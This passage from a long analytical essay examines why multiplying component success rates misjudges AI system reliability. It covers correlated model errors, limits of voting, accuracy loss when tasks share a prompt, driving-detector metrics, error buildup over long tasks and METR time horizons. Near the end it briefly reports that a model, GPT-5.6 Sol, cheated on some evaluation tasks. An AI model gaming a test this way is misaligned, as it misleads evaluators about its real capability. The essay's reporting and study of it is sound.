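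On average, a single version solved a problem completely 88% of the time. A majority vote raised this to 90% with three versions and 91% with five. Nogueira and colleagues calculated that three-version votes achieved only 43% of the gain that independent failures would have allowed, and five-version votes 44%. Their baseline treats all tests as equally hard, so it counts shared difficulty as dependence. That is the right choice here because a designer who multiplies failure rates also assumes that all tests are equally hard.

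### When models give the same wrong answer

A vote among models can still pick the right answer when most of them fail on the same input, if their wrong answers differ. For example, if three of seven models give the right answer and the other four each give a different wrong one, the right answer gets the most votes. But if those four all give the same wrong answer, that answer wins by four votes to three.

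Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, used two public leaderboards of multiple-choice questions to measure how often two models chose the same wrong option when both were wrong. On the Helm leaderboard, with 71 models and 14,042 questions, pairs of models agreed 60% of the time on average, compared with a third for random choices. On the HuggingFace leaderboard, with 349 models and mostly ten options per question, they agreed 42% of the time, compared with 13% for random choices. One Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same answer on 99.9% of the questions that both got wrong, although Kim and colleagues knew of no public connection between them.

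Models agreed more often when they came from the same company, shared a base architecture or were similar in size. More accurate models also agreed more often, even after Kim and colleagues accounted for those factors. A designer who replaces every component with a better model can thus expect fewer errors, but the remaining ones may be more alike. Some of the agreement could come from mistakes in the answer key, since accurate models would agree when the key is wrong.

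In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?*, Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues (2026) gave 15 models 305 four-option multiple-choice questions. The best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, answered 90.5% correctly and the weakest 57.7%. A vote of all 15 reached 84.3%, which was worse than the best model alone. If models with these accuracies failed independently, a majority would be right on about 98% of the questions. But when models were wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average.

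At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions. Manrique and colleagues conclude that the models collectively know the answer and that voting cannot recover it. The figure is weaker evidence of knowledge than it looks, because if 15 people guessed independently at random among four options, at least one would be right 98.7% of the time. Some of the shared failures also came from the test itself. One of the five questions that every model missed depends on a government resolution that the models were not given.

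### The ceiling on combining models

Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, calculates the most that combining models could gain. Let β be the share of requests on which every model is wrong. A vote and a router, which chooses a model to handle each request, both return one of the models' answers, so their accuracy cannot exceed 1 − β. This limit does not apply to a system that composes a new answer from several drafts.

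Chen tested 67 models from 21 providers on 330 competition mathematics problems. All 67 failed on 17 problems, so the estimate of β, the share of problems that every model fails, is 5.2%, with a 95% confidence interval from 3.0% to 8.1%. A system that picked one of the models' answers to each problem could therefore have scored at most 94.8% on this set. The best single model scored 83.6%.

The gap between the best model and the ceiling is hard to close. Chen trained a router on an easier mix of questions to predict from each question which of 15 models would be right. The router achieved 9% of the possible gain, with a confidence interval that included zero, and three stronger routers achieved none. Chen also tested majority voting in all 455 possible trios of these models. On average, the vote was 2 percentage points less accurate than the trio's best member on the easier questions and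 10 points less accurate on harder ones, because two weaker models could outvote a stronger one.

The average correlation between pairs of models, which designers often use to judge a group, does not determine β. Suppose three components each fail half the time, and any two of them fail independently. If all three are independent, they fail together on an eighth of requests. If instead either none or exactly two fail, with the four possible cases equally likely, each pair still fails independently, but all three never fail together. If either exactly one or all three fail, again with four equally likely cases, each pair still fails independently, but all three fail together on a quarter of requests.

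For the 67 models, a standard statistical model fitted to the pairwise correlations predicted a β of about 2%, less than half the observed value. The prediction was accurate for two models and got worse as Chen added more. The size of the error is uncertain because there were only 17 problems on which every model failed. The statistical model's prediction was also too low on programming problems, where all 18 models tested failed on 5 out of 63. An insurer that wants to know how often three retrieval services all miss the right clause should count those cases directly.

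The format of the test also affects how many shared failures it finds. On multiple-choice science questions, Chen found no question that every model missed. When the models had to write their own answers to 79 of these questions, they all failed the same 10. With options to choose from, at least one model in a large group is likely to guess correctly. The claims assistant reads documents and writes letters without a list of options, so a multiple-choice test would probably underestimate how often its redundant components fail together.

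### Which kinds of diversity help

Designers can vary the model, the programming language or the prompt, or mix human and machine work. Nogueira and colleagues compared groups of three programs that shared a model, language or prompt with groups that mixed models, languages or prompts. The table gives the gain from voting as a fraction of the gain expected if the programs failed independently.

| What the designer varies | All three the same | Mixed |
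|---|---|---|
| Model | 0.27 | 0.44 |
| Programming language | 0.37 | 0.44 |
| Style of prompt | 0.41 | 0.44 |

Changing the model helped most, and changing the prompt did very little, even when the prompt asked for an unconventional solution. But a group of similar, good programs can be more reliable than a diverse group of worse ones. With five versions, groups from a single model were 94% reliable, against 91% for groups from several models, probably because strong models wrote many of the solutions that passed the basic tests.

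Gorbett and colleagues found much the same when they asked whether one model can check another. They had 15 models judge true and false claims, and used simple classifiers to read the judgements from the models' internal activity. Errors were less correlated in pairs from different model families (0.26) than in pairs from the same family (0.36). But the share of false claims that both models accepted was only slightly lower for different-family pairs, at 8.9% compared with 9.8%, and with a second type of classifier it was slightly higher. Joint failure depends on each model's error rate as well as the correlation between their errors, so a less correlated partner that makes more errors may bring no benefit.

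Diversity helps when the models are similarly accurate. Chen compared groups of three different models of similar accuracy with groups of three answers from the best model. Errors had a correlation of 0.42 between different models and 0.80 between repeated answers. The mixed groups were on average 2.7 percentage points more accurate.

Evidence is mixed on whether using different programming languages reduces joint failures. Ron and colleagues looked at 146 pairs of versions in different languages where both versions had failed at least once. In 81 of these pairs, the two versions failed on exactly the same inputs. The circle mistake could cause this because a programmer can write the same wrong geometry in any language. However, Almeida and colleagues found that pairing C++ with Java or Pascal generally reduced joint failures more than pairing it with the closely related C.

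Almeida and colleagues also found that pairing a human-written program with an AI-written one generally worked best. For three programming tasks, they collected programs that people had submitted to a contest website before AI coding tools existed, and generated others with 14 models. They then measured how many times less often both programs in a pair failed together than a single program failed. On one task, for pools of programs that failed on average once in 100,000 tests, the ratio was 119 for two AI programs, 212 for two human ones and 407 for one of each. On another task, pairs from some mixed pools failed together less often than they would have if their failures were independent, which is the negative covariance that Littlewood and Miller had allowed for. On that task, human programs failed 43% of the time on a large block of test cases that the commercial models' programs almost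 always got right.

The ranking is more informative than the size of these ratios. A flawed program in this experiment fails at least one of 5,000 tests, so for a pool's programs to average only one failure in 100,000 tests, at least 95% of them must be perfect. The high ratios are therefore largely due to the low chance that two programs drawn from such a pool are both flawed. The calculation also assumes that the system can always identify the right answer when two answers differ.

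### Can redundancy pay without independence?

Redundancy helps when parts fail independently, but it can also help when they don't. *The Multiple Facets of Software Diversity* (2014) describes a model that Hatton published in 1997 to compare one highly reliable version of a program with several ordinary versions. Hatton argued that several versions can be worth having even when their failures are correlated.

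Ron and colleagues found support for this in their data. They formed all 17,296 possible trios from their 48 versions and took a majority vote in each. Failures per million inputs fell from an average of 387 for single versions to 131 for trios. About 68% of trios never failed, compared with 56% of single versions.

These averages combine two different effects. Voting removed nearly all the failures of the worst version, which accounts for more than half of the total. That version failed on 10,469 inputs, but no trio failed on more than 419. Voting did almost nothing against the shared mistake. The published totals fit a pattern in which 18 versions fail on the same 419 inputs. A trio then fails on those inputs whenever it contains at least two of the 18, which is true of 31% of trios, so the average is about 131 failures per trio. If so, correcting this one geometry mistake would have removed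 nearly all the failures that voting left behind.

Hatton's argument is also about cost. Money spent on voting could instead pay for more thorough testing of one version or for a better model. In the Colombian law test, the vote of 15 models beat 11 of its members and lost to the other four. The vote would have been useful to someone who couldn't tell beforehand which models were good, but someone who had run the test could get a higher score from one of those four at a fraction of the cost.

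### The Six Sigma Agent

*The Six Sigma Agent* (Patel, Surendira and colleagues, 2026) claims a far larger benefit from voting. Its system splits a business task into small actions, gives each action to several agents and takes the answer with the most votes. It starts with five agents and can use up to 13 when they disagree. Six Sigma is a manufacturing standard of 3.4 defects per million opportunities. Patel and colleagues report that their system meets this standard with agents that are each wrong on 5% of actions, an error rate 14,700 times lower than a single agent's.

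Patel and colleagues explain in an appendix that the defect figures follow from the binomial formula, which adds up the probabilities of every outcome in which a majority fails. The formula is valid only if the agents fail independently. The paper states this assumption explicitly and justifies it by pointing to the agents' different random seeds and sampling settings. But different seeds do not make a hard action easier, so the variance in Eckhardt and Lee's equation remains. The arithmetic is also off. For 13 agents with 5% error, the formula gives about one defect per million, so 3.4 per million is the target and not the calculated result.

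Patel and colleagues then relax the assumption. In their second formula, all the agents succeed or fail together with probability ρ, and otherwise they fail independently. This resembles the way safety engineers set aside a fraction of failures for common causes:

system failure probability ≤ (1 − ρ) · P_ind + ρ · p

Here P_ind is the probability that the vote fails if agents fail independently, and p is the probability that a single agent fails. Patel and colleagues report a correlation of about 0.08 between agents from different model families. Adding agents shrinks only the first term. With p at 0.05, the second term alone is 0.08 × 0.05 = 0.004, or 4,000 defects per million, more than a thousand times the target.

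Under this formula, 13 agents meet the standard only if the correlation, ρ, is below about 0.00005. But Patel and colleagues state that the system can tolerate a correlation of about 0.99. They seem to have solved the equation for 1 − ρ instead of ρ.

The formula is simple, and real agents might do better than it predicts. Voting may well improve the system a lot, since even 4,000 defects per million is far fewer than a single agent's 50,000. Patel and colleagues also acknowledge that a vote cannot correct systematic errors that all the agents share. But a calculation that assumes there are no such errors cannot support a figure of 3.4 defects per million.

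Direct testing could support a claim that the defect rate is below 3.4 per million actions, but showing this with 95% confidence would take about 880,000 independent, correctly graded actions without a single defect. Butler and Finelli, at NASA, made the general argument for life-critical software in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*. They argued that, at very high levels of reliability, experiments cannot justify the assumption that separately written versions fail independently. To show that a group of versions almost never fails together, testers would have to run about as many cases as they would for a single program with the same failure rate.

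## Does a component stay as competent inside a system as it was when tested alone?

Assessors who estimate a system's success rate by multiplying those of its components usually take each component's rate, p, from a test of that component alone. When components run in series, the exact calculation instead uses q, the component's success rate inside the assembled system when every earlier component has succeeded. Using p in place of q assumes that each component is as competent inside the system as it was alone.

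A component that does well when tested alone may do less well inside a system for three reasons. The system may give the component different inputs from those in the test, the component may have to share a limited resource with other work, or the test may have measured something that has little effect on the system's performance.

### Different inputs

The mix of inputs can change even if nobody modifies the component. In the earlier example, 80% of claims are easy, and each component scores 95% overall but does much worse on hard claims. The claims that the document reader handles correctly are 83% easy, so the retrieval service succeeds on 95.7% of them. It would succeed on only 82% of the claims that the reader gets wrong.

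That difference is small and favours the insurer. Changes in the form of the input can do more harm. Testers might give the writing model one correct clause in a tidy template, while the assembled assistant gives it three clauses, two of them irrelevant, and notes from earlier steps.

The text around a task can greatly affect a language model's performance, even if the task doesn't depend on that text. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?*, gave models pairs of unrelated mathematics problems and measured success on the second problem, counting a success if any of several attempts was right. Four DeepSeek models averaged 36.2% when the prompt contained nothing about the first problem, 57.2% when it included an answer to that problem, and 58.3% when it included the reasoning as well. The prompts also differed in their instructions,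 so the experiment can't show what caused the 21-point rise. But the same models had very different success rates on the same problems under different prompts, so a test with one of these prompts would be a poor guide to a system that used another.

### Tasks that share a prompt

To save money, a developer might ask one language model to do several jobs in a single prompt. *On the Fragility of Tasks under Composition* (Li, Brockmoeller and colleagues, 2026) tests whether the model still does each job as well as when given that job alone.

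They used eight models and eight sets of questions. For each model, they kept only the tasks that it solved alone in all three attempts. They then combined these tasks, unchanged, into prompts of 3, 6, 10 or 20 tasks and asked the model to answer them all in order. They compared the model's accuracy on each task in a group with its accuracy on that task alone.

The model's accuracy when tested alone came from fresh runs, separate from the three used to select the tasks. This precaution is important because a task that a model solves 80% of the time has about an even chance of passing a filter that requires three correct attempts, so its score would probably fall on any retest, whatever the prompt.

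Claude Opus 5's accuracy on GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, fell by about 7 percentage points at ten tasks. Three small models trained on DeepSeek-R1's written reasoning lost the most. Models lost accuracy on every set of questions except two that need little reasoning, one of which asks for facts in a single word or number.

Accumulated independent errors can't explain the drop that Li and colleagues measured, because it was a drop in accuracy on each task. Suppose a model gets each of ten tasks in a prompt right 98% of the time. If its errors are independent, it gets all ten right in only 82% of prompts, but its accuracy on each task is still 98%. If that accuracy fell to 91%, the model would get all ten right in only 39% of prompts, while an assessor who used the separate test scores would predict 82%.

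#### Why the models fail

The models reason in writing before they answer, and Li and colleagues counted how many tokens the seven open models spent on each task. The more tasks a prompt contained, the less the models wrote about each one:

reasoning per task in a group of k ÷ reasoning for the task alone ≈ kᵐ

The median value of m was −0.54, so with ten tasks, each gets about 29% of the reasoning it would get alone, and the ten together get less than three times as much as a single task would alone. Nobody had told the models to write less, and most responses used under a quarter of the text that the model could hold. Li and colleagues call this an implicit thinking budget.

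Models lost about the same proportion of their reasoning on long and short tasks, but their accuracy fell much more on the long ones. Li and colleagues infer that models write more reasoning than they need for short tasks, so cutting some of it does little damage, while they produce less excess reasoning on long tasks. They call tasks that fail under these conditions fragile.

Li and colleagues tested whether shortened reasoning could explain the failures by giving models one task at a time and cutting off the reasoning at roughly the length it had reached when tasks were given in a group. Accuracy fell again, most of all on tasks that need long reasoning. The drop was generally larger than it had been in groups, probably because stopping abruptly does more damage than planning to reason briefly. This is good evidence that too little reasoning is enough to cause the failures. Li and colleagues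 do not know why models shorten their reasoning, and they did not make these detailed measurements for Opus 5.

#### Grouping tasks by fragility

Each model tended to fail on the same tasks whatever the size of the group. The correlation between a model's losses at different group sizes was 0.81, after a correction for noise, compared with 0.24 between different models. An assessor can therefore measure which tasks are fragile for one model, but would have to measure again after replacing that model.

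Li and colleagues used these measurements to put fragile tasks in small groups or leave them alone, and put the others in large groups. Averaged over seven of the eight sets of questions, this kept accuracy at the level of separate prompts and used 43% fewer tokens. In the eighth set, competition mathematics problems, nearly every task was fragile and had to stay alone. For Opus 5 on GPQA-Diamond, the method used 24% fewer tokens, with 89.2% accuracy compared with 89.5% for separate prompts.

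An insurer can't measure the fragility of a claim that hasn't arrived yet. Li and colleagues therefore also trained a simple program to predict fragility from the wording of a task. It worked fairly well for the open models, saving 31% on average and losing an average of at most half a point on any set of questions. For Opus 5 it saved almost nothing and lost 2 points.

#### How large is the effect?

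The 7-point loss applies to groups of ten tasks that Opus 5 had reliably solved alone. On all of GPQA-Diamond, its score fell by only 0.9 points with random groups of six. The loss averaged 10.5 points across all eight models, and one of the models trained on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning fell from 49.1% to 23.6%, which is about what guessing would give on four-option questions.

Some newer models seem to shorten their reasoning less when given several tasks at once. For Qwen3.8 27B, released in 2026, the median value of m was −0.15, so each of ten tasks would get about 71% of the reasoning it gets alone. Training also affects how much accuracy a model loses when it reasons less. Li and colleagues tested the open model OLMo 3 7B at three stages of its training. It shortened its reasoning by similar amounts at every stage, but lost less accuracy after the last stage, in which it learned from rewards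 for answers that a program could check.

The experiment covers independent tasks of one type, but the jobs in a claims assistant are of different types and depend on one another, so the loss could be much larger or smaller. Li and colleagues suggest that developers use a separate agent with a fresh prompt for steps that need a lot of reasoning. This also makes the working conditions more like those of testing a component alone.

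### Earlier evidence from dependent questions

A language model can know the parts of an answer and still get the whole wrong. Press and colleagues measured how often this happens in *Measuring and Narrowing the Compositionality Gap in Language Models* (2023), using questions that require combining several facts. The compositionality gap is the share of questions a model gets wrong out of those for which it answers every sub-question correctly when asked separately.

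Combining the facts is another step in the series, with its own success rate. If a model combines facts correctly 70% of the time when it knows them all, the gap is 30%. Testing the facts separately doesn't measure this step.

Dziri and colleagues argued in *Faith and Fate* (2023) that models often match solution patterns from their training data instead of learning a general procedure. A model that does this can do well on familiar combinations of steps and fail on unfamiliar ones.

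Both studies used tasks whose parts depend on one another. Li and colleagues used unrelated tasks, which removed the combining step, and accuracy still fell. Their results also suggest that, unlike in 2023, models now write out long reasoning and can reliably solve every part of a hard set of questions, but may reason too little about each part when given them all at once. The best models now lose little accuracy when questions are given in moderately sized groups.

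### When joint accuracy equals the product

In *When Reasoning Meets Its Laws*, Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2025) state the product rule as a law that an ideal reasoning model should obey when two independent questions share a prompt. They call this property accuracy compositionality.

Liu and colleagues give two conditions under which it holds. Each question must have the same accuracy in the pair as alone, so that p equals q, and success on one must be independent of success on the other.

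Zhang and colleagues tested the law on 250 pairs of mathematics problems, each pairing problems from different subjects. They took eight answers to each question from each of 11 models and compared the logarithm of joint accuracy with the sum of the two separate logarithms, which should be equal under the law. The average difference was 49% of the average predicted value for Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, which came closest to the law, and 237% for a small DeepSeek model, which was furthest from it. Zhang and colleagues conclude that current models do not follow the law. Some of the difference must be chance, since eight answers give only a rough estimate of accuracy, and the measure doesn't show whether joint accuracy was below or above the prediction.

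In a second experiment, they trained models on pairs of problems for which the reasoning was about as long as when the two problems were solved separately. For the small DeepSeek model, the difference in accuracy fell from 237% to 69%. This fits the finding by Li and colleagues that how models allocate their reasoning affects joint accuracy.

#### Several attempts

The product rule also fails when a system can try more than once, even if both conditions hold. Suppose a model solves each of two problems half the time, independently, and gets two attempts. Liu and colleagues compare two ways of using those attempts.

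If the model answers both problems in each attempt, it gets both right with probability 0.25 per attempt. The chance that at least one of two attempts is completely right is 1 − 0.75², or 43.75%. If it makes two attempts at each problem separately, it solves each with probability 0.75, and both with probability 0.75², or 56.25%. The difference comes from cases where one attempt solves only the first problem and the other solves only the second. For success rates a and b and K attempts, the two probabilities are

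both in one attempt: 1 − (1 − a · b)ᴷ

each in separate attempts: [1 − (1 − a)ᴷ] · [1 − (1 − b)ᴷ]

If two components succeed independently with probabilities a and b on each attempt, multiplying their separate chances of succeeding at least once in K attempts can overstate how often they succeed together. The product equals the chance that both succeed in the same attempt when K is 1, but exceeds it when K is larger, provided that a and b lie strictly between 0 and 1. When a and b are both very low, the chance of succeeding together is about 1/K of the product, so with ten attempts the product overstates joint success about tenfold.

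Developers often report the share of tasks that a model solves in at least one of several attempts. If the components of a claims assistant succeed independently, multiplying their scores gives the probability that each component succeeds at least once, though not necessarily in the same run. The insurer would achieve that success rate only if the assistant could retry each component separately and recognise a correct result. An assistant that reruns the whole claim needs every component to succeed in the same run, and it too needs a way to recognise the correct run.

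Liu and colleagues also measured how often models solved both problems in a pair, using the 250 pairs from Zhang and colleagues. Across eight models, the average rose from 8.2% with one attempt to 33.3% with the largest number of attempts, which was 32 for one model and 128 for the others. The single-attempt scores are surprisingly low. A Qwen3 model with 4 billion parameters solved both problems in only 4.8% of pairs, yet a Qwen3 model of that size correctly answered 96.4% of problems from the same collection in groups of six in the experiment by Li and colleagues. At that accuracy, it would solve both problems in at least 92.8% of pairs, even if no pair contained two errors.

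Most of the shortfall therefore probably comes from the set-up. Liu and colleagues did not use each model's own chat format, and they made both answers share a limit of 10,240 tokens. Zhang and colleagues report single-attempt scores between 2.0% and 13.2% for the DeepSeek models, so their test of the law may have a similar problem. An insurer could make the reverse mistake by testing a model in its proper format and then building a system that uses a different format.

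### Perception scores and driving

Self-driving cars provide evidence from a physical task, although researchers do most of the testing in simulators. In a typical modular design, a detector finds vehicles and pedestrians in sensor data, a tracker follows them over time, a planner chooses a path, and a controller steers and brakes. Developers usually score the detector on recorded scenes. *Learning to Evaluate Perception Models Using Planner-Centric Metrics* (2020) warned that a higher-scoring detector may not make driving safer, and proposed scoring detectors by how much their errors change the planner's output.

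In *On Offline Evaluation of 3D Object Detection for Autonomous Driving*, Schreier, Renz and colleagues (2023) tested how well object detectors' scores predict driving performance. They trained eight types of detector and saved two versions of each, one halfway through training and one at the end. They put each of the 16 versions into the same driving system and ran the system on 36 routes of about 1.5 km in the CARLA simulator. The driving score was the share of the route the car completed, reduced for collisions and traffic violations.

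The table shows the size of the correlation between each detector score and the driving results. Average precision is higher when a detector finds objects without raising false alarms. The nuScenes Detection Score also accounts for errors in position, size, heading and speed. The scores in the last two rows measure how far the detector's mistakes moved the planned path.

| Detector score | Driving score | Number of collisions |
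|---|---|---|
| nuScenes Detection Score | 0.852 | 0.907 |
| Average precision | 0.805 | 0.903 |
| Average precision, weighted by heading accuracy | 0.742 | 0.894 |
| Average change in planned path | 0.784 | 0.770 |
| Change in the end point of the path | 0.703 | 0.653 |

These correlations are high, and the scores based on the planner did no better than the simpler ones. But the test was favourable. Schreier and colleagues computed the detector scores on records of the same drives, so the detectors' inputs did not change. Including half-trained versions probably widened the range of quality, which tends to raise a correlation. All the detectors were also used with the same planner, and another planner might depend on different details.

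A high correlation means that this system tends to drive better with higher-scoring detectors. An assessor still has to run the whole system to estimate how likely it is to finish a route safely, because the correlation does not convert an average precision of 0.8 into that probability.

#### Choosing a score that fits the task

A detector can get the same score for a harmless error as for a dangerous one. *Safety-Aligned 3D Object Detection* (Liao, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of two wrong estimates of a truck's position that standard measures rate equally, although one places the truck farther away than it is, so the car may brake too late. The paper's own measure checks whether the estimated outline covers the object as seen from the car and puts it no farther away than it really is.

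In an earlier simulation by the same group, the correlation with the collision rate was 0.699 for average precision, 0.806 for the nuScenes Detection Score, and 0.925 for the average of the nuScenes score and the new measure. The group designed the measure it was testing, so a comparison by others would be stronger evidence. When Schreier and colleagues gave more weight to nearby objects, the correlation of average precision with collisions similarly rose from 0.903 to 0.955. But its correlation with the driving score fell, because this weighting favours cautious systems that complete less of the route. The best way to score a component therefore depends on which result the system's users care about.

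Liao and colleagues also used the idea to train SparseDrive, a model that handles both perception and planning. They changed its training to put more emphasis on the parts of objects nearest the car, and report a collision rate nearly 30% lower.

#### Testing planners on recorded traffic

Developers can also test a planner on recordings by comparing its path with the one a human driver took. This is an open-loop test, because the planner's choices don't affect what happens next. In a closed-loop test, the car carries out the plan and the surroundings respond.

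Aich, Kulkarni and Ohn-Bar (2025), in *Scalable Offline Metrics for Autonomous Driving*, compared the two kinds of test for complete driving models on the same 36 CARLA routes that Schreier and colleagues used. They found an even weaker relationship than earlier studies had, and gave three reasons. Recordings contain few dangerous moments, so errors in those moments barely affect the average. Measuring distance from the human's path can treat moving one lane to the left and one lane to the right as equal errors, even if only one causes a crash. Small errors can also build up as the car drives. Giving more weight to errors in situations where the model was uncertain improved the correlation by over 13%.

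Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?*, collected published results for planners that developers had tested both open-loop, by comparing the planner's path with a human driver's, and closed-loop, by letting the planner drive. For seven planners, the rank correlation between distance from the human's path and closed-loop driving score was −0.36. A useful error measure would give a correlation near −1, and chance alone could easily produce −0.36 with so few planners.

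A newer open-loop score, from the NAVSIM benchmark, correlated much better with closed-loop driving. It multiplies penalties for collisions and for leaving the road by a weighted average of progress, safe distances and comfort. Across eight planners, its rank correlation with the closed-loop driving score was 0.90. The correlation was 0.83 for its progress component alone, but only 0.45 for its collision component. All eight planners scored between 97.8 and 99.5 on collision avoidance, so that component barely distinguished them.

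The planner SafeDrive had the best collision-avoidance score of the eight but came fifth in closed-loop driving. Wang and colleagues attribute this to penalties for slow driving. That explanation is doubtful because, by their account, speed is reported separately under the scoring rules for this comparison. The exact correlations are also uncertain, because there are only eight planners and the results come from different papers.

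*iPad* (2025) compared 20 saved versions of one driving model from different points in its training. Versions with better collision scores in open-loop tests, which use recorded drives, tended to do worse in closed-loop tests, while versions that made more progress tended to do better. The paper suggests this is because the other vehicles in an open-loop test follow their recorded paths whatever the car does, whereas real drivers react. A planner could score well in the open-loop test by avoiding vehicles that would have slowed down for it.

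Open-loop scores remain useful for screening because they are so quick to compute. Schreier and colleagues computed the detector scores from existing records in about four minutes, but needed three days to drive one detector through all the routes on a single graphics processor.

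## Do small error rates per step predict failure on long tasks?

Small errors can build up in any long task. An agent that settles a complicated claim might open dozens of documents, query several databases and write to three people, and one uncorrected mistake could spoil the settlement. A developer would like to use the agent's accuracy on single steps to predict how long a task it can finish.

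The simplest calculation treats the steps as components in series, all with the same success rate p, and applies the product rule. The agent gets n steps right with probability pⁿ. Setting this equal to the required success rate s and taking logarithms gives the longest task that meets the requirement:

pⁿ = s, so n = ln(s) ÷ ln(p)

| Success rate per step | Steps at 50% success | Steps at 80% success | Steps at 99% success |
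|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 69 | 22 | 1 |
| 99.9% | 693 | 223 | 10 |
| 99.99% | 6,931 | 2,231 | 100 |

An agent that gets 99% of steps right therefore fails half of its 69-step tasks. When errors are rare, dividing the error rate by ten lets an agent complete tasks about ten times longer at the same success rate. For this agent, that would raise accuracy on single steps by only 0.9 percentage points. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun et al., 2025) argues that this is why short benchmarks can make progress look slow while the length of task that models can complete is growing fast.

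The formula assumes that accuracy is the same at every step and independent of what happened at the others. It also assumes that the agent never corrects a mistake, so a single error ruins the task. This second assumption makes the formula too pessimistic for an agent that can notice and repair its errors, such as a coding agent that runs its own tests. Sinha and colleagues made both assumptions only for the calculation, then tested whether accuracy stays constant.

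### A running sum

Their task needs no planning or outside knowledge. The prompt contains a dictionary that assigns a whole number between −99 and 99 to each of 100 common five-letter words. At each turn the model receives one word, looks up its number, adds it to the running total and reports the new total. In the main experiment, the models had to answer without reasoning in writing first.

Five of the seven Qwen3 and Gemma 3 models were almost always right on the first turn. Yet within 15 turns, the best of them, Qwen3-32B, had made a mistake in more than half of its runs. A model with a constant accuracy of 99% per turn would not reach that point until turn 69. Accuracy per turn fell as the runs went on, even though the scoring checked only whether the model had changed the total by the right amount, so earlier mistakes did not count against later turns.

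The same models looked up numbers or added pairs of numbers almost perfectly over long runs when they did only one of these tasks. Their accuracy slowly declined when they had to keep a running total of numbers given in the prompt, and it was lowest when they also had to look up the numbers. Multiplying the scores for looking up and adding would not have accounted for the difficulty of keeping the total.

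### Self-conditioning

Accuracy could have fallen because the conversation was getting longer, or because it contained more of the model's own mistakes. To separate the two causes, Sinha and colleagues replaced the model's earlier answers with artificial ones, a chosen share of which were wrong, and measured accuracy at turn 100.

Even when the history contained no errors, accuracy was lower at turn 100 than at the start, so length alone does some harm. Accuracy fell further the more errors the history contained, an effect Sinha and colleagues call self-conditioning. This may be because language models learn to continue a text in the most likely way, and a series of mistakes is likely to be followed by another mistake. Three models with over 200 billion parameters were nearly perfect at turn 100 after an error-free history, but they also got worse as the share of errors rose.

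Self-conditioning doesn't affect the formula when one mistake ruins the task, because only runs without mistakes can still succeed, and self-conditioning has not yet begun in those. It matters for tasks in which an agent can recover from a mistake or earn credit for partial results, because the first mistake makes further ones more likely. Sinha and colleagues also read descriptions of failed runs from three more realistic agent benchmarks, and judged that between 20% and 48% of the failures resembled self-conditioning. These shares are rough because it is often debatable whether a step was correct.

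Reasoning before each answer removed the effect. Qwen3 models with their "thinking" mode on were equally accurate at turn 100 whether the answers in their history were all correct or all wrong. This may be because their training rewards successful answers as well as likely text, or because their written reasoning did not refer back to earlier answers. Showing a non-thinking model only its most recent turns also helped, but this works only if those turns contain everything the next step needs, as they do here because they include the latest total. Asking models to recheck their earlier work was less successful, because the Gemma models ran out of room for text and the Qwen models made new mistakes while checking.

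Thinking also lets a model do more steps at once. In another test, Sinha and colleagues measured how many words a model could add up in a single turn with at least 80% accuracy. Without written reasoning, even very large models such as DeepSeek-V3 could not add up more than six. With thinking, Gemini 2.5 Pro reached 120 words, Grok 4 reached 384, Claude 4 Sonnet 432 and GPT-5 2,176. If the formula held, GPT-5 would be making about one error in 10,000 steps and Gemini 2.5 Pro one in 540. Their success rates per step would then be 99.99% and 99.81%, and that small difference would let GPT-5 add up 18 times as many words.

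These results are for 2025 models. Researchers have kept a different measure of task length up to date, and it shows how much newer models have improved.

### Time horizons

The steps of a real task are hard to count, so METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, measures a task by how long it takes a human. It tests agents on tasks whose human times are known or estimated, then fits a curve of each agent's success rate against human time. An agent's 50% time horizon is the human time at which the fitted success rate is 50%. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the tasks come mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and the human times are those of a capable person who is new to the project. Horizons in other fields can be very different.

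In early 2025 the best model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, had a horizon of 59 minutes. By November 2026, models such as GPT-6 Astra could finish tasks that take a person about a work week, and the horizon was doubling roughly every 3.6 months, according to Faisal (2026) in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*. Faisal was reporting on METR's latest update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, in which Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) also warn that these capabilities are getting harder to measure.

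Individual time-horizon estimates have become very uncertain. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives an estimate of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. One reason is a shortage of long tasks. METR (2026) raised the number of tasks of eight hours or more from 14 to 31 in January, but only five of the 228 tasks then took 16 hours or more, according to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*. The estimates also depend on how METR scores cheating. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol cheated on some tasks, and its horizon was about 11 hours with those runs counted as failures, 71 hours with them excluded and over 270 hours with them counted as successes. METR did not consider any of these numbers robust.

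The trend in METR's time horizons is more certain than the horizons themselves. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) recalculated the results while allowing for uncertainty in how long the tasks take humans. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, but a systematic error in the human times as large as the typical difference between people would change the horizons by a factor of 2.3.

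A horizon of one week also means the agent fails half of week-long tasks. An insurer would want to know the task length at which the agent succeeds 99% of the time, and that depends on the shape of the success-rate curve far from the 50% point.

### Does an agent have a half-life?

In *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025), the philosopher Toby Ord proposed that an agent has the same chance of failing in each minute of a task, measured in human working time, however far it has got. The chance of failing at the next moment, given no failure so far, is called the hazard rate. If it is constant, success declines exponentially with task length, as in the formula for steps, so doubling the length of a task squares the success rate. The 50% time horizon is then the agent's half-life, by analogy with radioactive decay, in which the number of atoms also declines exponentially.

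Under the model, the 80% horizon should be 0.32 times the 50% horizon (ln(0.8) ÷ ln(0.5)). For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, METR measured an 80% horizon of 15 minutes and a 50% horizon of 59 minutes, a ratio of 0.25, which Ord considered within the margin of error. Exponential curves fitted the success rates of METR's agents about as well as METR's own curves, with one free parameter instead of two. Ord took this as indirect evidence that long tasks consist of many subtasks in series and that the agents of the time rarely recovered from failing one.

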